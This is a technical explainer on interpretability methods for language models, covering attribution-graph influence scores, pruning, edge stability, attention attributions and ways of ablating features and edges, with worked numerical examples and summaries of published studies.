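Many important features have no large edge to the answer because they act through other features. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up the effects along all paths. They put the edges into a matrix A with one row for each target and one column for each source. They then replace every weight with its absolute value and divide each row by its sum, so that each entry is one source's share of a target's input.

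Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive over paths of two edges, A³ gives those over three edges, and so on. The sum over all path lengths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. A node's influence is its entry in the logit's row of B. If the graph has several logits, the researchers average their rows, weighted by each token's probability. Anyone who programs this from the published pseudocode should note that it multiplies B by the logit weights directly. With targets as rows, the product needs B transposed.

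In an invented graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Austin" logit receives an input of 3 from "say Austin" and 1 from "Texas". "Say Austin" receives 4 from "Texas" and 1 from an error node. "Texas" receives all its input from the token "Dallas". After normalisation, the logit gets 0.75 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.25 from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets 0.8 from "Texas" and 0.2 from the error node.

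| Node | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Texas" | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Error node | 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Token "Dallas" | 0.85 × 1 | 0.85 |

"Texas" has a smaller direct edge to the logit but a greater influence, because it also supplies most of the input to "say Austin". The influences add up to 2.6 instead of 1 because each path counts in full toward the influence of every node on it. This matters for attribution halos because if the signal passed through five successive copies of "Texas" instead of one, with each passing it in full to the next and only the last feeding the later nodes, all five would have an influence of 0.85. A high influence is no evidence that a feature adds a step of its own.

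The terms of the series also give the average path length. The token "Dallas" has an influence of 0.25 through paths of two edges and 0.6 through paths of three, so its average path is about 2.7 edges long.

Because the scores ignore the signs of the edges, two nodes that cancel each other out can both score highly. Suppose a logit receives 3 from "say Austin", 10 from a feature X and −10 from a feature Y. The net input is 3, but the absolute values add up to 23, so X and Y each score about 0.43 and "say Austin" only 0.13. Removing X and Y together would leave the logit unchanged, while removing either one alone would move it by 10. Redundant nodes behave in the opposite way, with small effects when removed singly and a large one when removed together. An investigator who sees two high scores has to look at the signed edges to tell which case applies.

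Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In this example, X would then score 0.77 and Y would drop out of the ranking, even though Y suppresses X. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a 2025 paper on automating graph labelling, defines influence differently, as a signed contribution. Despite these problems, unsigned influence predicts the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the logit does.

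### How much of the computation the graph covers

A ranking of nodes is of little use if most of the influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues check for this with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines. The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. The replacement score counts only the influence that traces back to the tokens.

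In the invented Dallas graph, the replacement score is 0.85, the influence of the only token. To compute completeness, we take the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, which is 1 for the logit and "Texas" and 0.8 for "say Austin". Weighting the logit by 1, "Texas" by its influence of 0.85 and "say Austin" by its influence of 0.75 gives (1 + 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.8) / 2.6, or about 0.94. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to paths that contain errors. An error near the start of a path reduces the explained input of only one node, whereas the replacement score excludes the whole path.

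On the prompt about examiner interviews, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length may explain most of the gap. If each node in the cross-layer graph gets 80% of its input from something other than an error, a path of 2.3 edges avoids errors about 60% of the time. For the per-layer graph, with 78% and 3.7 edges, the figure is about 40%. These path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt, so the close match with the replacement scores may be partly luck.

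Neither score tests whether the transcoder computes its outputs the way the model does. The scores also mean something different when applied to a selected part of a graph. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement score is the fraction of influence that flows through features the method has grouped, so an ungrouped feature lowers the score just as an error does. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the simplified diagrams in their paper because these often leave out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem".

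### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph in two stages. They start with the nodes:

1. Compute every node's influence on the logits and sort the nodes from highest to lowest.
2. Divide each influence by the sum of all of them and keep a running total down the list.
3. Keep the nodes for which the running total is within a threshold, by default 0.8, and delete the rest with their edges.

They then recompute the matrix for the remaining nodes and prune the edges. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, so a large edge into an unimportant feature scores low. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the original nodes and a five-hundredth of the original edges. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make graphs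 readable.

In the invented Dallas graph, "Texas" and the token "Dallas" together hold 65% of the summed influence, and adding "say Austin" brings the total to 94%. A threshold of 0.95 removes only the error node. A threshold of 0.8 also removes "say Austin", even though that feature directly supplies three quarters of the logit's input. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, one node at the cut-off usually holds a much smaller share, but the choice of threshold can still remove a step from the explanation.

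Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Nodes removed by pruning count as errors in the completeness score.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default graph is small enough to study by hand, but 30% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from errors or from nodes that are no longer shown.

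Pruning may remove backup features that matter for ablation. A backup that is only weakly active on the prompt has small edges, so it is among the first nodes pruned, but it may compensate for a stronger feature when the investigator ablates that feature. Investigators should therefore save the unpruned graph and record how its weaker nodes respond to ablation.

### Edges that survive many settings

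Since the thresholds are arbitrary, one can ask which parts of a graph depend on them. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same graph under many combinations of node and edge thresholds and gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = (number of settings in which edge e survives) / (number of settings)

Edges that survive every setting form the core, those that survive at least half are contingent, and the rest count as noise. If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the core is just the graph from the strictest setting. Parekh therefore pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold. With thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges, few nodes survive but most of their edges do. With 0.9 for nodes and 0.95 for edges, more nodes survive but fewer of their edges do.

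The pruned graph depended heavily on the settings. Across nine settings, on short factual prompts given to Gemma-2-2B, pairs of pruned graphs shared on average only a third of their combined edges. The core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once, but its edges carried about 81% of the total absolute weight in the full graph.

To test whether the core affects the model's output, Parekh copied the activations of its nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards the first prompt's answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least one setting. Together, the core nodes can therefore transfer a good part of the answer.

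This is evidence of sufficiency, and the evidence on necessity is weaker. Ablating the core did more damage than ablating matched controls on 16 of 20 prompts. But the rank correlation between stability and the approximate effect of ablation was only 0.29, so an edge's stability only weakly predicts how much the model depends on it.

All the settings prune one graph by the same influence values. In a larger set of 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. Stability therefore misses whatever influence misses. A chain of near-identical copies can survive every setting, and so can two features when either alone would be enough. The core in *CIRCUS* contains what stays in the graph when the threshold changes, whereas a core node in an ablation study is one that the behaviour needs. Parekh's method can help an investigator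 avoid basing an explanation on an edge that a slightly different threshold would have removed, and it adds only about 5% to the time needed to compute the graph.

### Features that recur across prompts

A feature that appears in the graphs of many similar prompts is less likely to be an artifact of one prompt's wording. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* applies this idea to pairs of related prompts, calling a feature "scaffold" if it appears in both graphs and falls into the same group in both.

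In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) compared many more graphs. They used the same method and pruning, but traced the score of a linear probe instead of a logit. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activations. They traced probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs varied a lot from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers concluded that many different circuits share a stable core.

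The comparison with random features is a weak test. A feature that appears in very few graphs can hardly help predict scores over 100 prompts, so choosing the best predictors already favours common features. Frequent features also may not have the role that their place in the graph suggests. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts but responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. Palit and colleagues do not report ablating the recurring features as a group, so their results don't show whether the probe's score depends on them.

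They did ablate other groups of features. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing about 190 features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted next token. Removing about 347 features that appeared only in the logit's graph changed the token on every prompt and left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in a quarter of cases. A feature can therefore be core for one target and irrelevant to another on the same prompt. The groups contain hundreds of features, and the paper reports no test that removes equally many random ones, so the results don't show whether any single feature is necessary.

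Ameisen and colleagues suggest that investigators might ignore features that recur throughout a family of prompts, because these tend to be generic, like "this is a math problem". What Palit and colleagues call a core could therefore include features that others would discard as background, and those features may also be necessary.

A mechanism may also be present even when no single feature recurs across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them, but found none. Each candidate responded to only some of the prompts, and features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. The model may use one mechanism that the transcoder splits into several features, in which case comparing graphs feature by feature would miss it.

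One can also look for connections that hold across prompts in the constant weights between features, but many large weights link features that never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, they found such unused links even among the very largest positive weights. Their remedy is to multiply each weight V by a factor that measures how active the source is when the target is active:

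V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is the average over the sample. A source that is never active together with the target gets a value of zero. Many more of the remaining strong connections made sense to the researchers, but the factor can rank an extremely small weight highly. It also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active together with it.

### Missing attention patterns

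Changing the thresholds cannot recover information the graph never contained, such as why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph links the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added query-key (QK) attributions to attribution graphs. The query is the position that attends, and the key is a position it may attend to.

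Like Ge and colleagues, they split a head's attention score into terms for pairs of features, one from each position. If the features have activations a and vectors v, and W is the head's fixed matrix, each pair contributes

aᵢaⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

These contributions, together with terms for biases and reconstruction errors, add up to the score. The investigator can sort the contributions by size to see which pairs of features made the head attend.

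Connecting these explanations to the graph also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. Kamath and colleagues call a head's contribution to an edge its head loading. With transcoders, a vector may pass through several heads between two features. If the features are ten layers apart and the vector can pass through any of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer, there are 13¹⁰ (about 1.4 × 10¹¹) possible routes. The researchers avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. But they lose the exact edges through MLP layers, and their graphs have the same weakness as those of Marks and colleagues.

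The researchers used this method to explain the sentence about Aunt Sally. Some heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because of pairings between a "first name" feature and a "title preceding name" feature. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features in the attention calculation of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead.

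To do this, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads start to attend when earlier ones stop, a form of self-repair that an ordinary attribution graph cannot represent because its attention patterns are fixed.

In the question about the war, the important heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and they attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and they report that the results supported their account.

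QK attributions explain a single score, but attention depends on the scores of all positions because of the softmax function. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of the other words. The negative terms for those words are available, but the investigator has to find the relevant ones by hand. The analysis of Aunt Sally also leaves out the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

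### Suppressed features

Attribution graphs omit inactive features, so they also miss cases in which a feature matters because something has suppressed it. In Haiku, features for well-known people and other familiar things suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression is part of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but a standard graph shows neither the "can't answer" features nor the negative edges into them.

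An investigator who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed them down by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin and examining features active on at least one of them. This works only if the investigator can think of a suitable contrast.

They also propose ablating the active features and looking for inactive ones that then switch on. The same search could reveal dormant backups. On a prompt with 1,000 active features, it would take 1,000 model runs and would still miss any backup that activates only after two features are ablated. Testing all pairs would take almost 500,000 runs.

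## Ablating nodes and edges

To ablate part of a graph, an investigator must choose a replacement value, whether to apply it to a whole node or a single edge, and how to measure the effect. For transcoder features, the investigator must also choose which layers to intervene at and how large a change to make. Any of these choices can affect whether a node looks essential or irrelevant.

### The replacement value

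Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a component as

Δ = L(ablated model) − L(full model)

where L is the average loss over a set of prompts, measured against the full model's own predictions. An ablation can raise the loss in two ways. Through deletion, the model loses information about the prompt that it needed. Through spoofing, the replacement value introduces false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or has to process a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Replacing "Texas" features with "California" features on the Dallas prompt is deliberate spoofing, and the model then answers "Sacramento". An investigator who wants to know whether the model needs a node is interested only in deletion.

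The simplest replacement is zero, which removes everything the node writes. For an attention head, this can include a part that hardly changes from prompt to prompt but that later layers rely on. Suppose a head always adds between 9 and 11 units, with an average of 10, in the direction that some feature reads. Setting the head to zero removes about 10 units, even though the head's output carries very little information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average instead, which changes the feature's input by at most 1 unit.

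An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter in ablation. An autoencoder feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like a simple circuit of one head driving one feature. Replacing the same head's output with its mean over the test prompts raised the activation by 7%. The two methods agreed in another case, where ablating a different head cut a different feature's activation by about 30% under both. The exact sizes come from a single run.

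Zero is a more natural value for a transcoder feature, which is inactive on most tokens. It is also the attribution graph's baseline, because an edge weight is the source's activation times a constant and so measures the source's contribution relative to an inactive source. Setting a feature to zero can still cause some spoofing. If the "Dallas" features stay active while "Texas" is at zero, later layers receive a combination that may have been rare in training.

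A feature's mean activation depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. For example, a hypothetical "Texas" feature might have activation 4 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its mean over ordinary text is 0.004, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. Its mean over questions about Texan cities is close to 4, so mean ablation on those questions changes almost nothing, and the feature looks irrelevant even if every answer depends on it.

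Researchers can also take the replacement value from a run on another prompt. In resample ablation, they draw that prompt at random from the same task. The model really does produce this value, but it carries information from the other prompt, so spoofing can be strong. In counterfactual ablation, they use a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names in a sentence about Mary and John, so the replacement fits better with the rest of the computation.

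Li and Janson regard counterfactual values as the best of the earlier methods where a good matched prompt exists, but for some tasks such a prompt is difficult or impossible to write. Because the two prompts are so similar, the replacement value may also still carry useful information about the original. The test also covers only nodes whose values differ between the prompts. For example, swapping Dallas for Oakland in the question about the state capital barely changes the activation of a "say a capital" feature, so replacing one value with the other shows no effect even if the answer depends on the feature.

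Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss over the prompts

They find the best constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower Δ, because a random replacement averages over many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any extra loss from another such method must therefore come from spoofing.

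Li and Janson compared the methods on the sentences about Mary and John, ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 88.9% of that under counterfactual ablation. The ranking of components by optimal ablation also agreed best with the counterfactual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by zero-ablating heads and layers may therefore have nothing to do with missing information.

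Optimal ablation cannot be applied directly to an attribution graph, because the graph covers a single prompt. On one prompt, the least damaging constant is the node's original value, so Δ is zero for every node. The method needs a set of prompts on which the node's value varies. A feature that is equally active on all of them, such as "this is a math problem" in a set of sums, still gets a score of zero.

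| Replacement | What the effect measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The node's whole contribution | Later layers may receive a value they never met in training |
| Mean over a set of prompts | The part of the contribution that varies within the set | A node active on every prompt looks irrelevant |
| Value from a random prompt | Dependence on this prompt's value in particular | The other prompt's information misleads the model |
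| Value from a matched prompt | Dependence on the detail that differs | Nodes that serve both prompts look irrelevant |
| Loss-minimising constant | The least damage that losing the information can cause | Always zero on a single prompt |

It is sensible to start by setting each feature in the graph to zero, then repeat the important tests with the feature's value from a matched prompt. If the two results disagree, the investigator has to find out whether the feature carries information that both prompts share or whether setting it to zero disrupted the model in some other way.

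### Removing a node or a single edge

Ablating a node changes the input of every node that reads from it, while ablating an edge changes the input of only one of them. Edge ablation is possible because each node's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The researcher subtracts the source's contribution from the copy of the residual stream that the target reads, adds the replacement, and gives the rest of the model the original stream.

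In the invented Dallas graph, the "Austin" logit receives 3 from "say Austin" and 1 from "Texas", while "say Austin" receives 4 from "Texas" and 1 from an error node. Assuming that "say Austin" stays above its threshold, the ablations have these effects:

| Ablation | Input to "say Austin" | Input to the "Austin" logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 |
| Edge from "Texas" to the logit | 5 | 3 |
| Edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" | 1 | 1.6 |
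| Node "Texas" | 1 | 0.6 |

Removing the "Texas" node lowers the logit by 3.4, of which 1 comes from the direct route and 2.4 from the route through "say Austin". Ablating only the node shows that "Texas" matters, but not by which route. If "say Austin" has a threshold above 1, it shuts off completely and the logit falls by 4, with 3 of that coming from the route through "say Austin".

Researchers call it path patching when they restrict a change to chosen paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the search procedure by Conmy and colleagues, as its automated successor. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such a search applies its interventions iteratively, whereas simpler methods check each component independently. As Li and Janson describe it, ACDC works as follows:

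1. Start with every edge of the model in the circuit.
2. Ablate one more edge, on top of those already removed, and measure how much the loss rises.
3. If the rise is below a tolerance λ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for the next edge until none are left.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests the edges. Suppose the threshold λ is 0.1 and either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing the first raises the loss by only 0.02, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second then raises the loss by 1.5, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the other edge. An edge missing from an ACDC circuit may therefore still contribute to the behaviour, and investigators can detect such redundant pairs only by ablating both edges together.

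ACDC circuits can also contain edges unnecessary for the behaviour. Li and Janson developed an alternative that gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts all the probabilities together by gradient descent. On the sentences about Mary and John, with counterfactual ablation, it found a circuit of 385 edges, about half as many as the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss.

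### Features that write to several layers

A cross-layer feature writes to its own layer and to later ones, which makes it hard to remove. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting the feature's decoder vector from each layer's output as the model runs can count the effect twice.

In an invented example, a feature in layer 1 contributes 1 unit to the layer 2 MLP's output and 0.8 to the layer 3 MLP's output. In the original model, layer 3 produces its 0.8 only because it receives the unit from layer 2. If a researcher subtracts the unit at layer 2 and runs the rest of the model, layer 3's output therefore falls by 0.8. Subtracting the feature's contribution to layer 3 as well makes that output fall by 1.6 in total, twice what it should. The excess can become large over many layers.

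To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They record all MLP outputs on the original run and choose a range of layers. Within that range, they hold each MLP output at its recorded value minus the feature's contribution. In the example, layer 2's output falls by 1 and layer 3's by 0.8. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute their outputs normally from the changed residual stream.

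MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the change, so a long range blocks responses that the investigator wants to see. If the range covered the whole model, the experiment would test nothing because every MLP output would be preset. A short range, however, leaves out what the feature writes to later layers.

The acronym prompt from *Circuit Tracing*, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", illustrates the problem. Its "Analytics" features affect the answer, "DAG", mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features from layer 13 onward. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature over a range of layers to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, and to shrink if the range extended further, because the later features could then no longer react.

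For each group of features, the diagrams of this prompt use the end layer that reduced the logit most. Choosing the largest of many results makes the effect look bigger than it typically is. A fair comparison would put control features through the same search, or fix the layer range before looking at the results.

Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range after each change, so removing one feature can weaken later ones. It therefore includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, to the extent that the transcoder represents them. But it translates the model's state into features and back at every layer, and errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it changes less at a time.

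With frozen attention, some of these checks are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph contains a path from A to B to C to the answer. A contributes one term to the sum that forms B's input, and that term's weight is constant while attention is fixed. Removing A removes the term, so B's input falls by nearly the value of the edge. If the intervention range ends at the layer B reads from, the match is guaranteed. Only the later effects, on C and the answer, test the graph.

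On the Dallas prompt, for example, a researcher might suppress "Dallas" with attention frozen. A fall in "Texas" would be little evidence for the graph, but a fall in "say Austin" through "Texas" would be much better evidence, because the model's real MLPs have to pass the change on. To see whether the suppression also affects where the heads attend, the researcher would need a second run with attention left free.

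### The size of the change

Many published interventions do more than remove a feature's activation. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activation a by a steering factor M, which changes it by (M − 1)a. A factor of 0 is an ordinary ablation. A factor of −1 reverses the activation, which is twice the change of an ablation, and a factor of −5 makes six times the change. They call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc and report that they often need negative factors to change the model's prediction.

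On the acronym prompt, they inhibited each group of features with a factor of −1. Inhibiting "say _A" had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit until they increased the factor to −5. They attribute the weak first result partly to the size of the group, since "say _A" contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. The "say _A" group also influences the answer indirectly, through "say DA_".

The result at −5 is evidence that a path leads from this feature to the answer, but not that the feature is necessary. If even a change twice as large as removal hardly affects the logit, then by this test "say _A" is not a core node on this prompt. Other features may have the same effect, or "say DA_" may get enough input from elsewhere. Ablating the candidates together, rather than steering harder, can distinguish between these explanations.

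A large negative factor also creates a state that the feature could never produce, because a transcoder feature's activation is never below zero. The damage at −5 could therefore come from spoofing, and testing several factors gives some indication of whether it does. For example, if the logit falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 at factors of 0, −1 and −5, in proportion to the change in activation, the feature makes a small contribution that already shows when it is removed. If the logit instead falls by 0, 0 and 3, the effect exists only outside the feature's normal range and is weak evidence about the original computation.

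It also helps to compare each intervention with a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* intervenes on random features that match the original ones in number and in distribution over the layers but belong to none of the labelled groups. If steering the random features to −5 lowers the "DAG" logit as much as steering "say _A" does, the effect is not specific to "say _A". Larger activations and longer decoder vectors also produce larger changes, so it would make sense to match the controls on those too.

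### The measure of damage

The difference between two logits is suitable for studying a choice between two answers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that it is less meaningful when a prompt has several plausible continuations, because the result depends on which alternative the investigator picked. The logit difference also ignores all other tokens.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole distribution of next tokens before and after the ablation:

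KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, "Austin" has a logit of 3, and "Houston" and "the" have logits of 1. An ablation raises the logit of "the" to 3 without changing the others. The logit difference between "Austin" and "Houston" is still 2, but the probability of "Austin" drops from 79% to 47%, and the KL divergence is 0.31. But the KL divergence does not show whether the answer became more or less likely, because it is also positive when an ablation makes the model more confident in "Austin".

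Neither measure shows how the damage happened. Finding out requires looking at the activations of later features. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path, including the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as expected if the paths are separate.

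The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact number. An answer of 98 might suggest that the model was adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The later activations support the claim that two paths exist, but the exact wrong answers remain unexplained.

### Estimating ablations from gradients

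Ablating every node separately takes one run of the model per node. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (n′ − n) · g

The node's original value is n, the replacement is n′, and g is the gradient of the chosen measure with respect to the node. If the researcher sets a feature with activation a to zero, the estimate is −a × g. Unlike the paths in an attribution graph, this gradient runs through the model's real MLPs and attention patterns, so it can include effects on attention that the graph leaves out.

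The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which this makes important nodes look unimportant. One is saturation, which often affects attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one scores 8 points higher and gets 99.97% of the attention. Its weight hardly responds to small changes in the score, and the gradient is about 0.0003. If an ablation turns the lead of 8 into a deficit of 2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the estimated fall is only about 0.003.

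The other is cancellation, where a node raises the measure directly but lowers it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2.7, so the true total is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −2.97, the estimated total is 0.03, a tenth of the true value.

The improved version, AtP\*, addresses both problems. For the queries and keys that determine attention, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps that follow. This takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers, one of which carries the whole indirect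 effect. The estimate is 3 with that layer blocked, 0 with the node's own layer blocked and 0.03 in the other eight cases. The result is 0.36, so the method no longer misses the node.

In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, the attention correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention nodes. Blocking layers raised the ranks of three neurons that AtP had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling out. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation cannot explain its low rank.

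Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which nodes to ablate first. Ablating those nodes shows which ones the estimates overrated. To look for nodes that the estimates missed, they ablate random subsets of the remaining nodes and compare the results for subsets that contain a given node with the results for those that do not. This gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed node, provided that the effects of separate nodes roughly add up. That condition fails when two nodes back each other up. The estimates also approximate the effect of ablating one node at a time, so even perfect estimates would give both nodes low scores.

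For transcoder features, the estimates are often unnecessary, because one run per active feature is practical on a small model. They are more useful for edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes attribution patching as a way to approximate the effects of all edges in a single forward and backward pass, while ACDC tests edges without a linear approximation.

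David, who applied the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small, explains that a gradient estimate of A's effect on C includes any effect that passes through an intermediate node B. Getting the direct edge requires subtracting that path. If nodes A, B, C and D are in successive parts of a layer, the edge from A to D requires subtracting three paths: through B, through C, and through both. Transcoder graphs avoid this because the gradient is blocked at the MLP outputs.

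The resulting graphs were still not informative. The feature with the strongest effect on the output matched the model's most likely next token on only two of five prompts, and most of the features feeding into those two had no clear meaning. David concludes that autoencoders approximate the model too locally for their features to form an explanatory circuit, and that units spanning several layers are probably necessary. Five prompts on one small model can't establish that, but they show that a graph of apparently readable features may explain very little.

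### How well the graph predicts ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence, the score used for pruning, predicts the effect of removing a feature. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn by constrained patching and measured the KL divergence of the output. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the logit, and the feature's activation predicted it worst. It is therefore reasonable to test nodes in order of influence.

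They also measured how much each ablation changed the activations of later features, as a fraction of their original values. In this test, influence and effect had the rank correlation of 0.72, so the ranking by influence accounts for roughly half of the variation in the ranking by effect (0.72² ≈ 0.52). In their plots, relatively few pairs had a strong predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

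The test is easier to pass than it may seem. Each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, with attention frozen, so for nearby targets much of the agreement follows from the set-up. The researchers also took absolute values, because the influence measure has no sign. If the graph shows one feature exciting another, the pair would therefore count as a success even if removing the first feature made the second stronger. A harder test would use only pairs without a direct edge and check the direction of the effect.

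For a broader comparison, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They disturbed the models along random directions and the directions that features read, and also by changing earlier features, a method they consider the most realistic. For their largest dictionary, they report a similarity of 60 to 80%, depending on the layer and the kind of disturbance.

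If the predicted and true changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared error relative to the true change is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The measured error of 0.4 is close to this minimum, which suggests that one layer after the disturbance, the replacement model gets the size of the change about right and most of the error is in its direction. The researchers suspect that errors in size grow faster over later layers because the local model keeps the rescaling divisors fixed, while in the original model they adjust to the size of the stream.

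Predictions from an attribution graph are reasonably good for effects a few layers away and much worse for distant ones. An investigator can therefore test a long path in pieces, ablating each step and measuring the effect on the next one or two, before testing whether ablating the first step changes the answer. The whole path may fail this last test even if every piece passes, because small errors at each step can add up.

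Most of the interventions in *Circuit Tracing* succeeded despite these errors, but they were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed whole groups of features, picked the layer with the largest effect, and checked whether other groups became more or less active. The graph also predicts how each feature at each layer affects every other, and most of these finer predictions remain unconfirmed.

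Interventions guided by attribution graphs have also succeeded in FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for the model and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features during image generation. These results provide only indirect evidence about language models.

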